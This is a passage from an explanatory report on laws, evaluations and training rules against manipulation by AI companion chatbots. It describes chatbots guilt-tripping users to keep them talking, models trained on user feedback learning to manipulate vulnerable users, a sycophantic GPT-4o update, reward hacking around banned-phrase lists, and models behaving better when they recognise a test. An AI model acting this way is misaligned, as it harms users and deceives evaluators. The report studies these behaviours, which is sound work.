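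A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's consumer protection act. Private claimants under that act must show an injury to their "business or property", and the state's courts do not count emotional distress as such an injury. A teenager who was manipulated but spent nothing would therefore depend on the state's attorney general to act.

*Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, by the legislation tracker MultiState, reports that Oregon's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. MultiState thinks neither of the two laws it covers clearly distinguishes a companion chatbot from a customer service bot. Listing prohibited techniques doesn't solve this problem, because someone must decide that a product is a companion before the list applies.

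### China's rules on human-like services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, issued in April 2026, protect adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and education are excluded unless they involve such interaction.

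Article 8 forbids two practices that resemble manipulation. One is catering to users excessively, so that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. The other is using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. The measures define neither "excessively" nor "emotional manipulation".

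According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Investigators could look for such a goal in a provider's business plans or reward settings.

Article 19 is the most concrete. When a user asks to leave, for example by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. The fourth item on Washington's list also covers the moment of leaving, but Article 19 forbids any attempt to keep the person talking, whether or not the attempt involves guilt.

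The fines are tiny by European standards. Latham & Watkins puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious breaches or for refusing to correct them, and up to about $30,000 if a breach harms someone's life or health. A large company would worry much more about the authorities' power to shut down the service.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against chatbot companies without a new law, because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

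- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. For example, it would not ban an advertisement just because some viewers found it offensive. The statement left a narrow exception for extreme cases with clear tangible injury, citing for comparison the law that bans debt collectors from harassing people with late-night phone calls.

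Other parts of the statement are more useful against manipulation. A small harm to many people can be substantial, and an injury may be hard to avoid if a seller unduly influences highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients looking for a cure. The FTC can therefore reach emotional manipulation most easily when it costs people money. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons to trick players into buying things. Most of the purchases were small, and the FTC did not have to measure anybody's distress.

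Deception is a separate ground for FTC action and does not require proof of substantial injury. The FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it matters to their decisions. If a company targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

The FTC could easily bring a case against a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as a licensed therapist. A case over a chatbot that says it will be lonely would be harder, since the company could argue that no reasonable adult believes this. The FTC might do better by arguing that the company hid the important fact that it designed the goodbye messages to keep people talking.

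In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots and limit their negative effects, particularly on children. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is more serious for the companies but less closely related to manipulation. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of that story, reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The marketing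 documents could support a deception case, but none of the reported topics is emotional manipulation.

### Too narrow and too vague

Critics who find these laws too narrow usually object to the harm threshold or to the choice of protected groups. The European ban permits manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if it works on millions of people. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. Washington's list protects only people under eighteen, so it doesn't cover grieving adults.

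In a Chinese-language article on China's final measures, Dong and Wang (2026) similarly argue that the rules use too simple a test to identify vulnerable people and should take account of a user's mental state. Considering mental state would help adults in a crisis, but it would also give companies more information to exploit.

Dong and Wang also find the measures vague. They want a general definition of the services covered, followed by a list of examples, and a clearer division of duties between companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly. Washington's law combines a general definition of manipulative techniques with examples, but its weaknesses suggest that this method helps only when the examples are precise.

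Another objection is that legislators are interfering in people's private lives. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, comments that the American bills "seek to regulate loneliness" by deciding what a healthy relationship with a machine looks like. Xin (2026) compares an earlier draft of the Chinese rules with the laws in California and New York. In Xin's account, the American laws let adults decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme situations such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their real relationships. Washington and Oregon have since moved partly towards the Chinese approach, but only for minors. Extending Washington's list to adults would also make a First Amendment challenge more likely.

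The European ban is both too vague and too narrow. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" could describe a great deal of marketing, but the harm threshold then excludes most of what the phrase covers. This spares ordinary advertisers, but to know whether a goodbye message is legal, a company has to determine both whether it is manipulative and whether it meets the harm threshold, and both answers are uncertain. Washington's ban on simulated loneliness at the end of a conversation raises neither question. It doesn't protect adults, but it would be just as clear if it did.

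### The bereaved woman under three laws

Under Article 5(1)(a), the goodnight messages could count as a manipulative technique even if nobody at the company had planned them. They appear almost every night, so the company could hardly call them incidental. The woman might not otherwise have decided to drop her friends. Significant harm would be harder to show, because in the basic case she is happy. An authority could argue that months of isolation are reasonably likely to harm her later, or to harm other users in her position. But it would need evidence, and research on companion chatbots has had mixed results.

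In the illness variant, significant harm has already occurred. The European Commission does not expect a company to foresee depression caused by events in a user's life that the company doesn't know about. This woman had told the chatbot about the death, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen her illness. In the ignored variant, the company could still be in breach if the messages were likely to distort the behaviour of similar users and cause them significant harm. The woman could complain to the authority in any of the three versions, but the fine would not go to her.

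Washington's list does not protect her, because she is an adult. If she were 17 and the company knew it, the goodnight messages would closely match the fourth item, and the remarks about her sister would probably fall under the fifth. The yearly plan would matter only if the chatbot had presented it as necessary to continue their relationship. It would not matter whether she was happy, depressed or indifferent to the messages. The company's best defence would be that it had taken reasonable measures, but that would be hard to believe after a hundred similar nights.

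If she lived in China and used a Chinese app, Chinese regulators would have the strongest case. They could argue that the chatbot had made her emotionally dependent and harmed her real friendships, and her happiness would not rebut either claim. They would still have to show that the company had catered to her excessively and that this was why she had dropped her friends. In the ignored variant, she kept her friends and did not become dependent, so that part of Article 8 would not apply. The rule on leaving might apply in all three versions, depending on whether "goodnight" counts as a request to end the service and whether one more message about loneliness obstructs it.

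## Measuring manipulation in AI evaluations

Washington's law lists techniques that companion chatbots must not use on minors. Enforcing such a list, or judging whether it names the right techniques, requires measuring how often a model uses them and how they affect people. Researchers measure the two separately. A model's *propensity* is how often it uses manipulative cues. These are types of statement that researchers have listed in advance as manipulative, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Its *efficacy* is how much these cues change people's beliefs or actions. Measuring propensity resembles a conduct test, and measuring efficacy resembles an effect test.

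### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind measured both for its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant dealt with one subject: a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements.

In the investment task, participants first divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

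- The control group read flip cards that favoured one of the funds.
- The covert-goal group discussed the funds with the model, which had secret instructions to promote one of them, but not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
- The manipulation group also talked to the model, but here the researchers had told it to use particular manipulative cues.

After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants divided the money again. The researchers then offered them a talk with a financial adviser and a chance to stake a $1 bonus on their chosen mix of funds. In the policy task, they instead offered participants a petition to sign and a chance to support a campaign group with money from a $3 bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, and the researchers debriefed participants at the end.

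A belief counted as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale to the side that the model or cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if a participant already on that side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 people in the manipulation group flipped and 175 who could have flipped did not, so the odds of flipping were 1.87. Among the card readers, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

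| Outcome, compared with flip cards | Policy: manipulation / covert goal | Investment: manipulation / covert goal | Health: manipulation / covert goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

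The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% of those in the covert-goal group. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups, and only three of the twelve outcomes across all three subjects did. A model can therefore use manipulative cues much more often without becoming noticeably more persuasive.

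Participants were less likely to shift their beliefs in the model's direction in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when the model maligned a group of people or cast doubt on what others had told them. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, released after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data. They are correlations, so appeals to fear may not have made the model less persuasive. The model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

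The efficacy figures also don't isolate manipulation. Someone might change her investments because the model frightened her or because it explained what a fund was, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy." A fourth group, talking to a model that openly argued for one fund, would have helped separate manipulation from other persuasion.

The odds ratios also depend on the cards. In the health task, 59% of eligible participants in the manipulation group strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who read the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews. In the investment task, the figures were 49% for the manipulation group and 17% for the cards. The odds ratio is therefore 1.04 for health and 4.76 for investment, even though a larger share of the manipulation group strengthened their belief in the health task.

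Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants, but they were more likely to sign up for something or give up money. A study that measured only beliefs would have missed the difference in behavior.

### Benchmarks, goodbyes and real conversations

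A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, which lets researchers compare many models without recruiting human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. Three AI judges assessed replies from 14 models and found dark patterns in an average of 48% of the replies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the definitions are still instructive. "User retention" covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship. In one prompt, a lonely user describes a terrible day and asks the chatbot to be a friend, and a warm reply would count against the model. "Harmful generation" includes writing an essay in favour of starvation diets, which is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it.

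*CogManip* extends the benchmark approach to longer conversations, with 15 strategies, 1,000 scenarios and 13 models. Over several turns, a model can change tactics when the first one fails.

Tests often use a language model to play the user, which can distort the results. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% in the manipulation condition and from 8.8% to 22.3% in the covert-goal condition. They attributed the difference to how simulated people converse. They could also prompt the tested model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies.

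De Freitas and colleagues also used a simulated user in their audit of companion apps. Their definition of manipulation was a list of six tactics, which two of the researchers drew up after reading the apps' replies to goodbyes. The analysis included only the replies on which those two agreed. On the five apps that used these tactics, the share of replies containing them ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The audit does not cover users who close the app without saying goodbye, and they may be the majority. In three collections of chatbot conversations, only between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell.

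In their experiment, people stayed longest after a mild reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." They stayed for 98 seconds on average, more than twice as long as after "I exist solely for you". Extra time is a crude measure because protests count as engagement. The researchers coded a sample of conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

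In a separate survey, people rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app, whereas the pleading reply did. Together with DeepMind's result on guilt, this suggests that the most blatant cues, which are presumably the easiest to count, may not be the most effective. The two studies measured different outcomes, so this conclusion is tentative.

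*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential" rather than manipulation. A conversation has this potential if it could give users false beliefs about reality, or if users rely on the AI for moral judgements or let it make personal decisions for them. The model need not use any trick, and users had often asked for a verdict or a script themselves. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

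Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers also counted moderate cases and the other two kinds of potential, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in those about software development. The potential false beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel, such as whether a partner is "clearly a narcissist".

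In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was below average when users had sent an AI-written message and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to find conversations that mislead users.

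The word "potential" is a sensible precaution because a single conversation seldom shows what a user values or does next. Britain's statisticians were similarly cautious when they decided not to relabel non-physical abuse as coercive control.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether exposing manipulation weakens it. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw live labels that named its tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the other participants' did. This fits the view that manipulation depends heavily on being hidden. But a label that calls a chatbot manipulative may also make people distrust everything it says, including good advice.

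These researchers define AI manipulation by the chatbot's hidden objective. They wrote that objective themselves, so they knew which way the chatbot was steering users. Nobody knows this about a model that developed a tendency to steer users during training.

The designs would treat the bereaved woman's messages differently:

| Study | Who decides | "I'll be lonely" at goodnight | Doubts about the sister |
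|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | An AI judge, using eight cues chosen with expert advice | Probably an appeal to guilt | Probably a cue, as doubt about people around her |
| Kran and colleagues | Three AI judges, using the researchers' definitions | Yes, as user retention and as a claim to be like a person | No clear category |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Yes, as "emotional neglect" | Only in a reply to a goodbye |
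| Sharma and colleagues | A Claude model, using the researchers' scale | Not by itself | Yes, if they could mislead her about her sister |
| Smith and colleagues | The researchers who set the hidden objective | Yes, if it serves a hidden goal such as keeping her online | Yes, on the same condition |

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement between raters can look impressive when manipulation is rare. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 replies, flag 80 of them (8%) and agree about 900. Even if they flagged 8% at random, they would agree about most replies, because both would leave most of them unflagged. The agreement expected by chance is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8528. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the real agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

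κ = (0.90 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This kappa is so low because both raters flagged only 30 of the 130 replies that at least one of them flagged.

In a study by Kran and colleagues, a Gemini judge rated replies for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth). It agreed with human raters on 89% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. Agreement was highest on harmful generation, the category that has least to do with manipulating the user.

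Kappa also drops when raters flag nearly everything. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI help with creative work, raters found sycophancy so often that chance agreement was high, and kappa was 0.111. They also disagreed about how much agreeableness was excessive. For "tone policing", which had clearer markers, kappa was 0.630.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays more stable when one label is much more common than the others. For the two raters above, it would be about 0.88. Agreement on the same 1,000 judgements can look poor or excellent depending on the statistic, so a careful report should include the counts.

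Using a different agreement statistic doesn't make a vague category reliable. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about indirect expressions of self-harm, reports an AC1 of 0.898 among clinicians for suicidal intent but only 0.248 for the boundary of emotional distress. Clinicians evidently have trouble agreeing about distress, as the New Zealand judges did about "serious" distress.

Training can make raters more consistent. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), two people looked for manipulative design on the websites of companies that sell personal data. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.519 on the first 20 companies to 0.737 on the next batch, after they had discussed their disagreements. They may have come to understand the definition better, or they may only have learned each other's habits.

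The AI judge in Google DeepMind's experiments was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. The researchers then built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On these, the updated judge matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of the hard cases, the researchers also measured how well experts agreed with the judge and with laypeople, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople.

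The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to the expert view, but 0.15 is weak support for that conclusion. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, because it is large and the same judge produced both figures, though both percentages are less precise than they look.

### False alarms

A judge that makes few mistakes can still be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose a company runs an AI judge on 10,000 replies, of which 1% are manipulative. The judge catches 80% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

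- Of the 100 manipulative replies, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,900 others, it wrongly flags 495.
- It flags 575 in total, and 80 of those flags, about 14%, are correct.

If the company published the share of flagged replies as its manipulation rate, it would report 5.75% instead of the true 1%. It could correct for the judge's known error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can badly distort the result. If the judge actually flags 4% of harmless replies and the company assumes 5%, the corrected rate would be below zero.

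The same judge's flags would be much more reliable in an experiment that provokes manipulation. If 30% of replies were manipulative, about 87% of its flags would be correct. A judge validated in such an experiment may therefore perform badly on ordinary traffic.

Classifier errors matter for rates as low as those in Anthropic's data. The classifier used by Sharma and colleagues matched a human's rating exactly 74.29% of the time and came within one step 96.29% of the time, which is respectable on a four-step scale. But if it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, those errors alone would exceed the reported rate of 0.076%. The researchers say their figures are not high-precision estimates, and the rates are most useful for comparing subjects such as relationships and software.

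False alarms matter less if a person checks the flags before anyone acts on them. In the invented example, someone could read all 575 flagged replies in a few days. Finding the 20 manipulative replies the judge missed is harder, because they are scattered among the 9,425 it didn't flag.

### What short tests miss

None of these designs covers a period close to the bereaved woman's four months. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, and most of the experiments lasted minutes. De Freitas and colleagues compared 5-minute with 15-minute chats and found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both. That shows a curiosity hook can work after a very short acquaintance, but the study did not test its effect after a hundred nights of conversation.

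Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest what a longer study might look for. They propose that companions can do harm partly because the relationship has no natural end, and they cite Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a chatbot. They haven't tested this idea, but their definition of harm is useful because it compares the user's life with the companion to life without it and to life with a more responsibly designed one.

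A company could make the second comparison without sending anyone new manipulative messages. If its app already sends guilt-inducing goodbyes, the company could remove them for a random half of consenting users. Six months later, it could ask both groups how often they see their friends.

Experiments also include few of the people most at risk. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. If the rate were the same among participants, an experiment with 1,000 people would include three or four severely vulnerable people, and what happened to them would barely affect the average for the whole group.

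Ethics rules rightly prevent researchers from causing serious harm, so the DeepMind participants risked no more than a bonus of a few dollars. The European ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A person's willingness to put $1 in a risky fund is weak evidence of what they would do with their savings, and a larger sample would not make it stronger.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The written reasoning of some recent models includes remarks that a conversation looks staged. Benchmark prompts often look staged; one *DarkBench* prompt, for example, is an earnest argument that the Earth is flat. Real participants are more convincing, although secret instructions to promote a fund may still reveal the experiment to the model. Logs of ordinary use largely avoid this problem, so an evaluator who finds far fewer manipulative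 cues in tests than in real conversations should distrust the tests.

### Company risk thresholds

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* expands on the methods and results behind that report.

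No odds ratio translates directly into severe harm. The highest ratio in the experiments, 4.76, came from a task in which people divided imaginary money, and the comparison group read unpersuasive cards. Better cards would have lowered the ratio without making the model any safer. Google can compare each new model with the last one on the same tasks to see whether efficacy is rising, but it still has to judge what level is too high.

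The threshold also concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, rather than how it normally behaves. A companion app could therefore gradually separate some of its users from their families and still stay well below the threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and in 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk in that category. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework covers only severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company planned to deal with the risk through rules on political use and investigations of misuse.

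The decision is consistent with that definition, since no experiment on persuasion has come close to showing harm on that scale. But manipulation may do a small amount of harm to each of millions of people, and a framework designed for catastrophes will tend to miss it. Removing the category also meant OpenAI's framework no longer required a persuasion rating before a release.

OpenAI took on part of that duty again in July 2025, when it committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test scores how a model responds to a user who seems too attached to it. This is closer to the bereaved woman's situation than a persuasion rating, but the test would need to include users who, like her, say they are happy.

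## Rules against manipulation in AI training

A company that finds manipulative replies in its tests will want to train its model to stop producing them. It usually starts from its written training specification, which affects the model only after staff turn it into examples and scores. The specification's meaning can shift at each stage.

### From a written rule to a reward

Suppose a developer's specification includes the sentence "do not manipulate users". Training might then go like this:

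1. Staff, or another AI model, write conversations that illustrate the rule, and the model learns to imitate the good replies.
2. The model writes several replies of its own to each of thousands of new prompts.
3. Human raters or a grading model score every reply against the rule.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, makes high-scoring replies more likely in future.

The sentence doesn't define manipulation, so whoever writes the examples has to decide what it means. If all the examples concern pushy selling, the model may never learn that the rule applies to saying goodnight. Ordinary conversations won't supply the missing examples, because relevant ones are rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about one in 1,200 of the Claude conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues showed emotional attachment to the AI. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000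 conversations would contain about eight.

Graders apply their own understanding of "manipulation", and they often disagree about it. The reward is also only a number, so a model that loses points for "I'll be lonely without you" might learn only to avoid the word "lonely".

A list of banned phrases makes the graders agree, but it makes that last problem worse. Suppose a companion app rewards replies for keeping users talking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts 1 for any phrase on the list:

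| Reply to "goodnight" | Keeps users talking | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be lonely without you." | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| "Off you go, then. I'll just sit here in the dark." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Goodnight, sleep well." | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Training on these rewards favours the second reply, which applies the same pressure in other words. If the developer added "in the dark" to the list, training would favour another wording that the list doesn't cover. The developer could have the grader judge the meaning of a reply instead, but the model would then tend towards whatever pressure the grader fails to recognise. The surest remedy is to stop rewarding the model for keeping people talking.

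A list of phrases can still be useful as a set of examples. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". If the model had stopped using only the phrases in the notes, it could still have written "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the kind of goodbye that kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

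### The texts of OpenAI and Anthropic

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), has a section called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user feels like giving up on all her friends. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". In an acceptable reply, it sympathises, then asks whether she has told her friends how she feels.

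Another section forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own and lists "psychological manipulation" as one way of doing so, but does not define the term. The provision on flattery is more specific. The facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the model should not change its position just to agree with someone. When a user says goodbye, the model should respond in kind, and an answer such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" counts as a violation.

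These provisions differ in force. "Respect real-world ties" is a root-level rule, which nobody using the model can override. The instruction about goodbyes and the ban on lying are defaults, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model may be able to override them with explicit instructions. The bereaved woman's main protection would then be "Respect real-world ties", which is much harder to apply to a single goodnight message.

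OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. OpenAI lists no change to the adult provisions on real-world ties in either update.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude and, according to the company, plays "a crucial role" in training. It comes closer to defining manipulation than the Model Spec does. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. This test is close to the hidden-influence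 account of manipulation, so it has the same difficulty with open guilt trips.

Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether a person would endorse relying on it if they thought about it. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other people to turn to. An earlier Anthropic training text, known as the "soul document", had a similar provision that Claude should not encourage excessive reliance "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest" (extract in wphillipmoore, 2026, an online research log).

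The provisions use different kinds of test. A relationship test depends on what has developed between the parties, as in the law of undue influence. An appeal to judgment leaves the grader to decide what a broad term means.

| Developer | Provision | Main kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer a goodbye with a goodbye | Conduct |
| OpenAI | Don't change the facts to suit the user's opinion | Conduct |
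| OpenAI | Don't initiate "undue emotional familiarity" | Conduct, with judgment about "undue" |
| OpenAI | No relationship that undermines human ties | Relationship and effect |
| OpenAI | No psychological manipulation in pursuit of an agenda | Judgment |
| Anthropic | Appeal to emotion only if accurate and relevant | Conduct, with judgment about "relevant" |
| Anthropic | Don't exploit psychological weaknesses | Judgment |
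| Anthropic | Reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Relationship, with judgment about a hypothetical |
| Anthropic | Don't flatter | Judgment |

Only the first two tests are easy to grade from a single exchange. To apply the relationship tests, a grader would need months of conversation and some knowledge of the user's life outside the conversation. The test of reflection fits the bereaved woman's situation best, because it takes her opinion into account without accepting her happiness as final. But nobody knows what she would say on reflection, and a grading model that guesses will apply its own standard for a good life.

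A specification can also permit what other developers forbid. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its products. The document had allowed romantic conversation with children. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The document was clear about what it allowed, so more precise wording would not have prevented the problem. Publishing a specification at least lets outsiders object to it without relying on a reporter to obtain it.

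### Evidence from training

The clearest demonstration that training can produce manipulation is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly, so an average over all users would have looked reassuring.

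The researchers also had AI judges filter out bad replies during training, which helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment used simulated users, which are cruder than real ones, and models that were small by current standards. It shows what models can learn from such a reward, but it doesn't measure how often they learn it in commercial training.

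A commercial case followed within months. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything users proposed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

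The Model Spec already told the model not to flatter people. The rule failed because another reward outweighed it, and better wording would not have helped. *SpecEval* (2025) treats the episode as a reason for outsiders to check whether models follow their developers' specifications. In its audit of 16 models from six developers, the best Anthropic model averaged 84% on Anthropic's own rules, and the best OpenAI model averaged 79% on OpenAI's, with lower scores on some provisions, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now out of date, but an average can still hide a failure on the most important rule.

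OpenAI has since published its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. The company says models still fall short because training can't cover every situation and may lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach the wrong thing. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

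OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, training it to recognise when someone was using it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that the company defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI found that the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards across several kinds of sensitive conversation.

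These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from clinicians who reviewed responses. OpenAI reported that the clinicians, despite having written guidance, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. The figures also count replies, so they don't measure whether anyone became less dependent on ChatGPT or saw more of their friends.

Anthropic measured flattery in a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), an automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier detected flattery in 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

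Dividing "sycophancy" into four questions gives a grader much more guidance than the word alone. Two of the questions work poorly for spirituality, where people disagree about what has merit. In conversations about relationships, the model usually has only one side of the story, and simply agreeing with a user's complaints about her sister may do as much damage as inventing an accusation.

### Rules and standards

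Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, which someone applies case by case afterwards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule is easy to follow and check, but it will sometimes be wrong. The speed limit slows drivers on an empty road at dawn and permits them to go 30 in thick fog. A standard can get both situations right if the person applying it has good judgment.

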